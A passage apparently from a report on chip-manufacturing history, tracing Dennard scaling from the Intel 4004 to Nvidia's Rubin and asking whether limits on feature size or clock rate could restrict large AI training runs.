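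Other chips of the time also show how much performance depended on design. Slater (1995) reports in *Intel Boosts Pentium Pro to 200 MHz* that the 200 MHz chip ran integer programs almost twice as fast as a 133 MHz Pentium, which Intel also made at 0.35 µm. A factor of 1.5 came from a faster clock and 1.3 from more work per cycle, on a die more than twice as large. Digital's Alpha 21164 was nearly twice as fast as the Pentium Pro in floating-point work, although it had coarser 0.5 µm features.

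Finer features did greatly increase the number of chips Intel could make. The older Pentium measured 163 mm² at 0.5 µm, and Gwennap expected a redesigned 0.35 µm version to measure about 90 mm². He estimated that the shrink would at first double the number of good dies per wafer, from about 65 to 130, and that fewer defects would later raise it to more than 180, about 2.8 times the original number.

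Gwennap also expected the market to need 30 to 40 million Pentium-class chips a year by 1996. If all of them had been 200 MHz Pentium Pros, a year's supply would have had a combined peak of 6 to 8 quadrillion FLOP/s, which six to eight H100s reach with 16-bit numbers.

### Testing the scaling rule from 10 to 0.35 µm

Dennard's rule makes a definite prediction for a shrink of 28.6 times, and the two Intel processors miss it in opposite directions:

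| Quantity | 4004 | Pentium Pro | Change under Dennard's rule | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 190 | 28,000 | × 816 | × about 150 |
| Clock rate | 0.74 MHz | 200 MHz | × 29 | × 270 |
| Supply voltage | 15 V | 3.3 V | ÷ 29 | ÷ 4.5 |
| Maximum power per mm² | 0.08 W | 0.18 W | × 1 | × about 2 |

The power figures are rough. The 4004's rating of 1 W may be well above what it normally drew, and the Pentium Pro's 35 W includes the separate cache chip.

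Density fell short by a factor of 5.6, and wiring explains about half of that. The name "0.35 µm" refers to the gate. The wires on Intel's process were wider, with a pitch of 0.88 µm in the lowest layer and 1.16 µm in the next two, according to Gwennap. If the 4004's metal lines and the gaps between them were both 10 µm wide, its wiring pitch was 20 µm. Shrinking that to 1.16 µm is a factor of 17, which allows about 300 times the density. The Pentium Pro had four layers of metal compared with the 4004's one, but it also had to carry far more signals across a much larger die.

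A factor of two remains, and much of it probably comes from the type of circuit. The 4004 used only p-channel transistors, while the Pentium Pro used CMOS, which pairs each n-channel transistor with a p-channel one. The two types need different silicon around them, and the designer has to leave space between them. The p-channel transistors also have to be wider to carry the same current, because holes move more slowly than electrons. Intel's process also added some bipolar transistors, which are faster but bulkier.

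Regular circuits came much closer to the prediction and even passed it, as Slater's figures for the cache chip and Gwennap's for a single memory cell show:

| Circuit in Intel's 0.35 µm process | Transistors per mm² | Relative to the 4004 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium Pro processor | 28,000 | × 150 |
| 512-kilobyte cache chip | 128,000 | × 670 |
| One memory cell (six transistors in 21 µm²) | 286,000 | × 1,500 |

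Transistor density within a single process therefore varied tenfold depending on the chip's design. A regulator who inferred a chip's transistor count from its feature size and area could be wrong by a similar factor.

The clock rate rose 9.5 times more than the rule predicts, mainly because Intel did not lower the voltage as the rule requires. A shrink of 28.6 times should have taken the supply from 15 V to about 0.5 V, but the Pentium Pro ran at 3.3 V. In Dennard's formula, switching delay is proportional to the square of the gate length divided by the voltage. The squared length fell by a factor of 816 and the voltage by 4.5, so the transistors should have become about 180 times faster. The n-channel transistors should have gained even more from the change from holes to electrons. The actual gain was smaller because electrons approach a top speed in strong electric fields, and the field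 in the Pentium Pro's transistors was about six times that in the 4004's.

Pipelining also raised the clock rate. The 4004 finished one instruction before it began the next. The Pentium Pro divided the work into about fourteen stages, each working on a different instruction, so a clock cycle had to be only long enough for one stage. The 4004's cycle also had to allow time for sending 4 bits from one chip to another. The Pentium Pro did most of its work within its package, and its connection to the rest of the computer ran at 66 MHz, a third of the internal clock rate. That connection was 90 times as fast as the 4004's, while the internal clock was 270 times as fast. These effects overlap, so the extra factor cannot be divided exactly among them.

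The chip's power density was two to four times that of the 4004, depending on how much power the 4004 really drew. The National Research Council's formula gives an increase of about 67 times, because the voltage had stayed high. CMOS accounts for much of the difference. In the 4004's circuits, current ran continuously through every gate that was switched on, whereas in CMOS one transistor of each pair is off and current flows mainly during switching. Most transistors in a large processor are also idle in any given cycle. The move to CMOS was a one-time change that greatly reduced heat, which allowed the industry to make chips faster.

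The step from 0.5 to 0.35 µm is a cleaner test because Intel made the same Pentium Pro design in both processes. The die shrank to 64 percent of its old area, rather than the 49 percent given by the square of the feature ratio. The clock rate rose by a third, from 150 to 200 MHz, compared with the 43 percent the rule predicts. The voltage rose slightly, from 3.1 to 3.3 V. Maximum power rose from 29 to 35 W on the smaller die, so by 1995 a shrink was already increasing the power per square millimetre.

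### ASCI Red

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and its Department of Energy wanted computers that could simulate the weapons instead. ASCI Red was the first machine in the resulting programme. Intel built it for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico from 9,216 Pentium Pros, most of them in 4,536 computing nodes of two processors each. It had 594 gigabytes of memory, filled 85 cabinets and covered 150 m². It drew about 850 kW, not counting air conditioning.

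Intel tested ASCI Red in December 1996 with Linpack, which times how long a computer takes to solve a large set of linear equations. Intel used 7,264 processors, about three quarters of the machine, to solve 215,000 equations. According to Netlib's *The Intel ASCI Option Red system*, they reached 1.068 trillion FLOP/s out of a possible 1.453 trillion. In June 1997 the full machine reached 1.34 trillion. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, ASCI Red was the world's fastest computer for three years, helped by a later upgrade to 333 MHz processors.

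Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer* puts the contract at $55 million, while Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) reported $46 million. The larger figure is about $6,000 per processor, when Intel listed the 200 MHz chip at $1,325 and Slater put its manufacturing cost at $250. Most of the money evidently went on things other than the processors, including memory, the network and engineering.

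Making the processors required very little of a chip factory's capacity. Gwennap's estimates of good dies per wafer imply between 0.6 and 0.9 fatal defects per square centimetre. At that rate, a 200 mm wafer would yield 20 to 40 working Pentium Pros, and ASCI Red's 9,216 processors would take between 200 and 500 wafers. A factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month starts that many in less than a day.

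ASCI Red was far too slow to train large AI models. At 1.34 trillion FLOP/s, it would need about 24,000 years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size is about three times as large as the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and a draft treaty discussed later would ban any larger run. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly train with 16 bits or fewer, but shorter numbers would not have helped much. The Pentium Pro's floating-point unit completes at most one operation per cycle whatever the length of the numbers, so shorter ones would only have saved memory and network traffic.

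Finishing the run in one year would take 24,000 copies of ASCI Red, with over 200 million processors in total. They would cost $1.3 trillion at the original price and draw 20 GW. The processors alone equal five to seven years of the Pentium-class production that Gwennap expected.

### A chip built for neural networks

In the early 1990s, several companies made chips specifically for neural networks. One of the best known chips was CNAPS, from Adaptive Solutions in Oregon. It had 64 small processors on a die about 27 mm on a side, made with 0.8 µm features. Each processor had a multiplier for 8- and 16-bit integers and 4 kilobytes of memory, and all 64 carried out the same instruction at once. At 25 MHz, the chip did 1.6 billion multiplications per second and added each result to a running sum, for a total of 3.2 billion operations per second. That is 16 times the Pentium Pro's peak, from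 an older chip with less than four times the area and features more than twice as wide.

The regular layout also solved the problem of defects on such a large die. At one fatal defect per square centimetre, dies of about 720 mm² would have seven on average, and fewer than one in a thousand would have none. Adaptive Solutions built 80 processors into each chip and needed only 64 of them to work, so most chips could still work with a dozen defects as long as none hit the shared circuitry.

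Lower precision allowed still more arithmetic. The ANNA chip from Bell Labs, made with 0.9 µm features, used partly analogue circuits with 6-bit weights and 3-bit inputs to do about 5 billion multiplications per second on roughly 30 mm². This precision was enough to recognise handwritten digits with a network already trained on another computer, but not to train the network.

Scaling CNAPS to 0.35 µm gives an idea of what an AI chip could have done in 1995. The features shrink by a factor of 2.3, so the same die holds 5.2 times as many processors, about 330. If the clock rate rose in proportion, to 57 MHz, the chip would do 38 billion operations per second. With deeper pipelining and the Pentium Pro's 200 MHz clock, it would reach about 130 billion.

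Scaling down from the H100 gives a similar answer. The H100 has about 3,500 times the Pentium Pro's transistor density and 9 times its clock rate, and performs 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. A chip of the same size, with the same share of its transistors doing arithmetic but the Pentium Pro's density and clock rate, would perform 990 trillion / (3,500 × 9), or about 31 billion 16-bit FLOP/s. This is probably a little low, since multipliers and memory pack more tightly than the Pentium Pro's irregular logic.

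At 38 billion operations per second, an H100 is worth about 26,000 of these hypothetical chips, compared with 5 million Pentium Pros. The difference changes what a determined buyer could do at 0.35 µm. Large training runs typically get about a third of the hardware's peak speed, and at that efficiency the three ways of completing 10^24 FLOP in one year compare as follows:

| Hardware | Number of chips | Power |
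|---|---|---|
| Copies of ASCI Red (at Linpack speed) | over 200 million | 20 GW |
| Hypothetical 0.35 µm AI chips | 2.5 million | about 90 MW |
| H100s | about 100 | 70 kW |

The power figures for the AI chips and the H100s exclude memory, networking and cooling. The figure for the 0.35 µm chips assumes that their power per square millimetre is that of a Pentium Pro, reduced in proportion to their slower clock.

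A 200 mm wafer has room for about 27 of these dies. If half of them work, making 2.5 million chips would take about 185,000 wafers, or nine months' output from a factory that starts 20,000 a month. If each chip cost twice as much to make as a Pentium Pro, the chips would cost $1.25 billion. The builder would also have to pay for a factory, the memory and the network. Judging by ASCI Red's price, these could cost several times as much as the chips.

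Connecting the chips would be harder than making them. Before ASCI Red, even its builders doubted that 10,000 processors could work together for long. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*, Justin Rattner of Intel recalls that the idea had seemed "ludicrous". The designers predicted a hardware failure every 27 hours, but the finished machine averaged several hundred hours between failures. A machine with 270 times as many chips and the same failure rate per chip would fail every hour or two. ASCI Red's engineers expected that saving its entire memory to disk would take about five minutes, so the larger machine could tolerate frequent failures if its storage grew in proportion. It is less certain that the network would work, because nobody has tried to train a model on millions of slow chips.

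A legal limit of 0.35 µm would therefore prevent anyone who had to buy ordinary processors from completing a 10^24 FLOP run. It probably would not stop a government with its own factory, several billion dollars and a few years. To stop such a government, a law would also have to limit how many chips one owner could connect, or what the chips were designed to do.

### Who prints 0.35 µm today

Factories still make 0.35 µm chips in large numbers. TrendForce's *Russia Reportedly Completed the Manufacturing of a Lithography Machine* (2024) lists the car, energy and telecommunications industries as users, and Tom's Hardware's *Russia develops its first chipmaking tool* adds military equipment as a possible use. Chips that control power often need thick insulators to withstand high voltages and gain little from finer lines. The contract manufacturer X-FAB offers a 0.35 µm process for such products.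 The small processor on the original Arduino Uno, a hobbyist circuit board, also belongs to this generation. ASML, Canon and Nikon still sell mercury-lamp machines capable of this resolution.

Russia has recently joined them. Its chipmakers had relied on foreign machines. Dutch media cited in Heise's *Chip production* reported that they had imported obsolete ASML equipment from China. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC), near Moscow, developed a 350 nm machine with the Belarusian company Planar and finished testing it in December 2024, as TrendForce (2025) reports. In September 2025, ZNTC signed a supply contract with a company in the Element group, a Russian chipmaker. By April 2026 the machine was on sale, and ZNTC planned to start producing a 130 nm model in 2027, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026).

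The machine uses a solid-state laser instead of a mercury lamp and takes 200 mm wafers. Its exposure field is 22 by 22 mm, compared with 3.2 by 3.2 mm for earlier Russian equipment, according to www1.ru's *With a resolution of 350 nm* (2025). The new field is large enough for a whole Pentium Pro, whereas even a 4004 would not have fitted in a single exposure on the older equipment. In *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool*, Tom's Hardware doubts whether ZNTC can build the machines in volume.

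A good stepper of the mid-1990s exposed around 60 wafers an hour. With twenty layers per chip, that makes three finished wafers an hour, or about 24,000 a year allowing for some downtime. About eight of the Russian lithography machines, if they were as fast, could print the 185,000 wafers for the hypothetical AI machine in a year, with dies made slightly smaller to fit the field. The factory would also need etching, deposition and implantation equipment, clean materials and people who know how to get a good yield. But a regulator who set the limit at 0.35 µm could not rely on lithography machines being scarce, since a country under heavy sanctions has built its own.

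## The 90-nanometre Pentium 4 and the end of faster clocks

Intel introduced the 90 nm version of its Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, on 2 February 2004, a little over eight years after the Pentium Pro. It had 125 million transistors, 23 times as many as the Pentium Pro, on a die of 112 mm², and it ran at up to 3.4 GHz, 17 times the Pentium Pro's clock speed. At the launch, Intel (2004) promised "headroom for the next wave of technologies". In 2002 the company had talked of taking the Pentium 4 design to 10 GHz. It expected Prescott to reach 5 GHz, according to AnandTech, but the fastest version it sold ran at 3.8 GHz.

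### A chip that ran too hot

The previous Pentium 4, made at 130 nm, had 55 million transistors on 131 mm² and was rated at 89 W at 3.4 GHz. The first 3.4 GHz Prescott was rated at 103 W, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Stakes Its Vision of the PC Future with 775 Launch*. Power per square millimetre had risen by 35 percent at the same clock rate.

Prescott was also slightly slower on some work. AnandTech's *Intel's Pentium 4 E* (2004) found that it compiled software 8 percent more slowly than its predecessor at 2.8 GHz and 4 percent more slowly at 3.2 GHz. Intel had divided the processor's work into about 31 pipeline stages, compared with about 14 in the Pentium Pro. The longer pipeline allowed a faster clock but wasted more work each time the processor mispredicted which way a program would branch, so the design made sense only if the clock rate kept rising. Intel's Steve Pawlowski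 later told The Register (2011) that buyers at the time wanted the part with the most gigahertz.

Intel raised the clock to 3.6 GHz and then, in November 2004, to 3.8 GHz. Intel (2005) rates both versions at 115 W. That is about 1 W per square millimetre, nearly six times the Pentium Pro's figure. The cooler had to keep the top of the package below 73 °C. If the silicon still got too hot, a circuit on the chip switched the clock off and on until the silicon cooled.

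Intel had already cancelled Tejas, Prescott's planned successor, on 7 May 2004, along with a server version called Jayhawk. According to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*, it brought forward by 12 to 18 months its dual-core processors, which put two complete processors on one chip. A spokesman denied any engineering trouble, although IT World Canada noted reports that Tejas used even more power than Prescott. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), which summarises a New York Times article, says Intel acknowledged a "thermal wall". IBM's Bernard Meyerson said that "classical scaling is dead".

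Intel kept its plan for a 4 GHz Pentium 4 a few months longer. It postponed the chip in July and cancelled it on 14 October without giving a specific reason, as Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported. Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, apologised for the cancellation in front of 4,000 people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*.

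Gruener pointed out in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* that Intel's clock rates had risen more than 750-fold in 25 years, from 5 MHz in 1979. That is about 30 percent a year. The Register (2004) expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in 2006, but its first desktop chip with a standard clock of 4 GHz came out in 2014. Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, but would have run at more than 700 GHz if clock rates had kept growing as they did before 2004.

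### Why the voltage stopped falling

The leakage that Dennard and colleagues had noted in 1974 grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls:

leakage current ∝ e^(−threshold voltage / (n × kT/q))

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature, q the charge of an electron, and n a number around 1.4 that depends on how the transistor is built. kT/q is 26 millivolts at room temperature and about 31 in a hot chip. Lithography cannot change it, so Horowitz's *Scaling, Power and the Future of CMOS* lists "kT/q does not scale" among the reasons that voltages stopped falling.

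With these values, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. Shrinking a transistor with a threshold of 0.35 V by a factor of 1.4 should lower the threshold to 0.25 V, so each transistor leaks about ten times as much, and there are twice as many per square millimetre. Such an increase did not matter when leakage was a thousandth of a chip's power, but two or three generations later leakage was comparable to the power that did useful work. AnandTech put leakage at a few watts in the first Pentium 4, made at 180 nm, and at 35 to 50 percent of the 3.8 GHz Prescott's power, which would be 40 to 58 W.

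If the threshold voltage cannot fall, the supply voltage cannot fall much either, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Cutting the supply from 1.4 to 1.0 V with the threshold fixed at 0.35 V reduces that margin by 38 percent, compared with 29 percent if both voltages had fallen in proportion. The transistor then switches more slowly than the rule predicts. Supply voltages had fallen from 3.3 V in the Pentium Pro to about 1.4 V in Prescott, but chipmakers then found it hard to go below 1 V (The Shape of Code, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, 2026).

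Current also leaked through the gate insulator, which was only five or six layers of atoms thick in places. Intel largely fixed this in 2007, at 45 nm, with a hafnium-based insulator that could be thicker without weakening the gate's control of the channel. AnandTech reported that Intel expected the new insulator to cut gate leakage more than a hundredfold. It did not change kT/q, so Intel still could not lower the threshold voltage.

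Intel's engineers knew about the problem by 2002, the year of the 10 GHz talk, when *Life Is CMOS*, by Sery, Borkar and De, described ways to control leakage. AnandTech blamed Prescott's design as much as its transistors. Adders running at 7.6 GHz, twice the main clock, needed fast transistors that leaked heavily, and the fast clock meant that the chip needed many amplifiers to get signals across the die in time. AnandTech argued that the industry could contain leakage and that Intel's mistake was making the pipeline so long. This was partly right. Intel's next design, in 2006, had a shorter pipeline and did more work per cycle at a lower clock rate. But containing leakage meant keeping the threshold voltage from falling, so clock rates did not return to their earlier growth.

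### Shrinking at a fixed voltage

The power a chip spends on switching follows the National Research Council's formula, with an added term for activity, the share of transistors that switch in a given cycle:

dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

The table applies the formula to one shrink by a factor of 1.4, with activity unchanged and leakage left out:

| Quantity | Dennard's rule | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock | Fixed voltage, slower clock |
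|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage² | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock rate | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Power per mm² | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Switching events per second per mm² | × 2.7 | × 2.7 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

If Intel had kept raising the clock speed at a fixed voltage, a 112 mm² chip that drew 115 W at 90 nm would have drawn about 225 W after one shrink and 440 W after two. Even at a constant clock speed and the same voltage, power per square millimetre rises by 40 percent per generation. A chipmaker that cannot remove more heat has to slow the clock or leave some transistors idle. Either way, each shrink provides about 1.4 times as much switching instead of 2.7 times.

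Dennard himself accepted the new conditions. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) projected the effects of continued shrinking at a constant supply voltage.

### More cores

A designer with twice as many transistors can build one larger processor or two copies of the old one. AnandTech quotes an estimate by Shekhar Borkar of Intel that the larger processor would be 40 percent faster, while two smaller ones could do 70 to 80 percent more work. The second processor helps only if the software can use it.

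Intel's first mainstream dual-core chip, the Pentium D of May 2005, put two 90 nm Pentium 4 cores on a 206 mm² die. The 2.8 GHz version was rated at 95 W, less than the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4, yet its two cores together ran 47 percent more clock cycles per second. But a program that could use only one core got 26 percent fewer cycles per second than on the 3.8 GHz chip.

Amdahl's law gives the limit for any number of cores. If a fraction f of a program's work can be split evenly among N cores and the rest has to run on one, then:

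speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

If 90 percent of a program's work can be divided among cores, 64 cores make it 8.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. If 99 percent can be divided, 64 cores make it 39 times as fast. Programmers who had relied on each new processor to speed up their old code now had to rewrite it, and much of it was hard to divide among cores.

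### Dark silicon

Extra cores also use power, and by 2011 several research groups doubted that chips could keep all their cores running. In *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Esmaeilzadeh defines dark silicon as the part of a chip that must stay off at all times because of power limits.

In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) estimated how large that part would become. They used the speed and power of 20 Intel and AMD processors made at 45 nm to work out the least power and area a core needs to reach a given speed. They then scaled these results down to 8 nm using two forecasts of how transistors would improve, the industry's official roadmap and a more cautious forecast by Borkar. For each generation, they added cores to a fixed area of 111 mm² in the model until space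 ran out, power reached 125 W or adding more brought too little gain. They repeated this for many core designs and for 12 programs written to run in parallel.

Under the official roadmap, 21 percent of the core area would be dark at 22 nm and more than half at 8 nm. Over the five generations, the number of transistors would grow 32-fold, but the programs would become only 7.9 times as fast on average. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, a later version of the study, gives a speedup of only 3.7 times under Borkar's forecast.

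Borkar's forecast is probably the better guide. It implied that a 3.06 GHz processor of 2008 would run at 4.1 GHz by the 8 nm generation, while the roadmap implied 11.8 GHz. Desktop chips of the late 2010s ran at 4 to 5 GHz. In Borkar's forecast, voltage falls by only 16 percent over the five generations, and the power of each transistor falls to 22 percent of its starting value. With 32 times as many transistors in the same area, power per square millimetre would rise sevenfold if all of them stayed as active as before.

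Much of the silicon was dark because the programs had too little parallel work for it, so power was only part of the problem. When the team raised the power budget to 500 W, eight of the 12 programs still ran no more than ten times as fast. Under the official roadmap, the best chip at 8 nm had 442 cores, but 35 cores gave 90 percent of its speedup.

Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011), in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable*, objected that designers did not have to leave parts of a chip switched off. A designer can instead run every core more slowly, as in the last column of the table above, or use more of the area for memory, which draws little power per square millimetre. Neither remedy restores the lost speed of a program that needs one fast core.

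### Why neural networks suffered less

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. If a layer applies a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights to 4,096 inputs of 4,096 numbers each, it produces about 17 million results. Each result is a sum of 4,096 products, and no sum depends on another. The layers must run one after the other, but each contains about 69 billion multiplications, enough to occupy many thousands of slow arithmetic units. Supplying those units with data is usually harder than finding enough work for them.

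Graphics processors have many such units because the pixels of an image can also be computed in parallel. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006, also a 90 nm chip, had 128 arithmetic units running at 1.35 GHz. Each could do a multiplication and an addition per cycle, for a total of 346 billion 32-bit FLOP/s. The 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 could do four operations per cycle, or 15 billion FLOP/s. The graphics chip was therefore 23 times as fast at arithmetic as the Pentium 4, with four times the area and about a third of the clock rate.

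### Clock speed as a legal limit

After 2005, smaller features still increased transistor density and reduced the energy of each switching event. The H100 has 88 times as many transistors per square millimetre as Prescott. Switching energy falls by about 30 percent per generation in Borkar's forecast, compared with 64 percent under Dennard's rule. A limit on feature size therefore still means that the chips a factory makes can do less arithmetic, and that each operation takes more electricity.

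A limit on clock rate restricts much less. A cap of 3 GHz would have banned the faster office computers of 2004 but would allow the 1.8 GHz H100. Lowering the cap to the Pentium Pro's 200 MHz would cut an H100 to about 110 trillion FLOP/s, still 7,000 times the Pentium 4's peak. Its owner could make up the loss with nine times as many chips. Together, these might use no more electricity than the original chips at full speed, since a slower chip can run at a somewhat lower voltage, although leakage and memory would offset part of the saving.

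Clock rate is also easy to change. Some Pentium 4s lowered their own clock rate and voltage when they overheated, and the change in clock rate took about five millionths of a second, according to Intel's datasheet. An inspector who found a chip running at 200 MHz would not know how fast it ran the next day, unless the manufacturer had permanently locked its maximum speed.

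## AI accelerators from 28 to 3 nanometres

In the 2010s graphics processors became the standard hardware for training neural networks, and Nvidia began designing some of them mainly for that purpose. The table shows how Nvidia's fastest data-centre chip changed from 2012 to 2026. The speeds are peak rates, reached only when every arithmetic unit is busy in every clock cycle. The K20X had no 16-bit arithmetic, so its figure is for 32-bit numbers. The B200 and Rubin each consist of two dies, and their areas are estimates.

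| Chip | Node | Transistors (billions) | Silicon area (mm²) | Transistors per mm² (millions) | 16-bit FLOP/s (trillions) | Power (W) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 28 nm | 7.1 | 561 | 13 | 3.9 | 235 | 0.25 |
| P100 (2016) | 16 nm | 15.3 | 610 | 25 | 21 | 300 | 0.7 |
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 21.1 | 815 | 26 | 125 | 300 | 0.9 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 54.2 | 826 | 66 | 312 | 400 | 1.6 |
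| H100 (2022) | 4 nm | 80 | 814 | 98 | 990 | 700 | 3.35 |
| B200 (2024) | 4 nm | 208 | about 1,600 | 130 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 8 |
| Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | 336 | about 1,600 | 210 | about 4,000 | about 2,000 | 22 |

Nvidia announced Rubin for the second half of 2026. The anonymous website siliconeposh lists it as still in sampling at the end of that year and entering volume production in early 2027.

Comparing the P100 with the V100 nearly isolates the effect of design, because the V100's TSMC 12 nm process is a refinement of the P100's 16 nm process and the two chips have almost the same density. The V100 has a die a third larger but is six times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, and nearly all of that gain came from design. The H100 and B200 also use closely related processes, both refinements of TSMC's 5 nm generation. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100, mostly because it has two dies, each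 only about 14 percent faster than an H100.

The A100 needed no EUV machines. TSMC printed its original 7 nm process with immersion DUV and multi-patterning, as SMIC later did.

### A thousandfold gain in ten years

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave a well-known breakdown of this progress at the Hot Chips conference in August 2023. He measured inference, which means running a network after training, and counted 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X and 4,000 trillion for the H100. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, divides the gain into four factors, which multiply to 1,000:

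| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Number formats (32-bit to 8-bit) | 16 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Process technology (28 nm to 5 nm) | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

Shorter number formats bring a gain because they need much smaller multipliers. As in long multiplication, the circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly as the square of the number of digits. Numbers a quarter as long need a multiplier about a sixteenth the size. Dally's figures for 45 nm circuits show an even larger difference. A 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 7,700 µm² and uses 3.7 picojoules per multiplication, compared with 282 µm² and 0.2 picojoules for an 8-bit integer multiplier. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors of short numbers because each result is a sum of thousands of products.

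A processor uses less energy per calculation when each instruction does more arithmetic, because the instruction's overhead is shared among more calculations. On Dally's figures, the overhead of fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs is about 30 picojoules. One 16-bit multiplication with an addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so an instruction that does only this spends 95 percent of its energy on overhead. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, units that multiply two small tables of numbers at once. The first generation did 64 multiplications and additions per instruction (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Those 64 take about 110 picojoules. With the same overhead of 30 picojoules, each multiplication and addition uses 2.2 picojoules instead of 31.5, or about one-fourteenth as much.

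Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. If at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, an H100 can skip half the work and double its speed. This helps a developer only if the network still performs well with half its weights removed.

Dally's comparison therefore starts with 32-bit arithmetic and ends with 8-bit arithmetic that skips half the operations. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to mixing formats in this way, because a chip doing 4-bit arithmetic is less capable than one doing 16-bit arithmetic and the numbers cannot keep getting shorter. With 16-bit numbers and no sparsity, the H100's gain over the K20X is about 250 times. Dally's 2024 update, *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, puts the gain at 5,000 times over twelve years by counting the B200's 4-bit operations. Of that gain, he attributes a factor of 3 to process technology and a factor of 2 to the doubled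 die area. Four-bit numbers can be halved in length only twice more before they reach a single bit.

### How density can rise eightfold and process technology give 2.5

The H100 has 7.8 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the K20X, but Dally credits process technology with a factor of only 2.5. The H100's specifications help to explain the difference. Its ordinary 32-bit units, like those in the K20X, reach 67 trillion FLOP/s. This is 17 times the K20X's speed, because the H100 has 6.3 times as many of these units and runs them at 2.7 times the clock rate. Its tensor cores, doing 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, are 59 times as fast as the ordinary units on the same die. Multiplying 17 by 59 gives the same thousandfold gain.

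This second count attributes much more of the gain to manufacturing, although the factor of 17 also includes a larger die and three times the power. The shrink made room on the die for Nvidia's tensor cores. Dally attributes their gains to instructions and formats, even though a 28 nm chip could have held far fewer of them. He does not derive the factor of 2.5 in his slides, but it is close to the fall in energy per switching event. Under Borkar's forecast of 30 percent less energy per generation, that energy would fall by a factor of 2.9 over three generations. Where heat limits a chip, energy per operation matters more than the number of transistors that fit.

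A manufacturer restricted to 28 nm could still copy the H100's number formats and tensor cores. At the K20X's transistor density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 6,300 mm², or eight dies the size of the H100's, so the manufacturer would need about eight chips to replace each H100. It would need about twenty if the chips ran only at the K20X's clock speed. Each chip would perform between 50 and 130 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, at least thirteen times the K20X's rate for 32-bit arithmetic.

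Google had already built a 28 nm chip along these lines. Its first Tensor Processing Unit, which went into service in 2015, did 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a die smaller than 331 mm². That was 23 times as many as the K20X, which was made at the same node on a much larger die. The Tensor Processing Unit could run trained networks but was not suitable for training them.

### More chips and better chips

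Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted growth rates to 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. Dense 16-bit speed grew 62 percent a year, doubling every 1.43 years, while rated power doubled only every 15 years and launch prices every five. For the fastest chip of each year, power doubled every 8.5 years and price every 3.4, so part of the progress at the top came from bigger, hotter and more expensive chips. Nvidia also moved silicon away from 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but AI developers do not. 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 and has since fallen.

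The world's stock of AI computing power has grown much faster than the speed of individual chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 and that Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of it. If chips improve by a factor of 1.6 a year, the number of chips, adjusted for their size, must have doubled each year. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the power needs of the largest AI computers also doubled annually, while their energy efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.34 a year.

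IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40 percent of the growth in training computation to larger numbers of chips, 33 percent to longer training runs and 27 percent to better chips. On a logarithmic scale, Dally's factor of 2.5 is 13 percent of a thousandfold gain, and the more generous factor of 17 is 41 percent. Applying these shares to the 27 percent from better chips suggests that finer features directly account for roughly 4 to 11 percent of the growth in training computation. This estimate is rough because the periods do not match exactly, and it leaves out the effect of finer features on how many chips a factory can make from a wafer.

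### What old nodes cost to run

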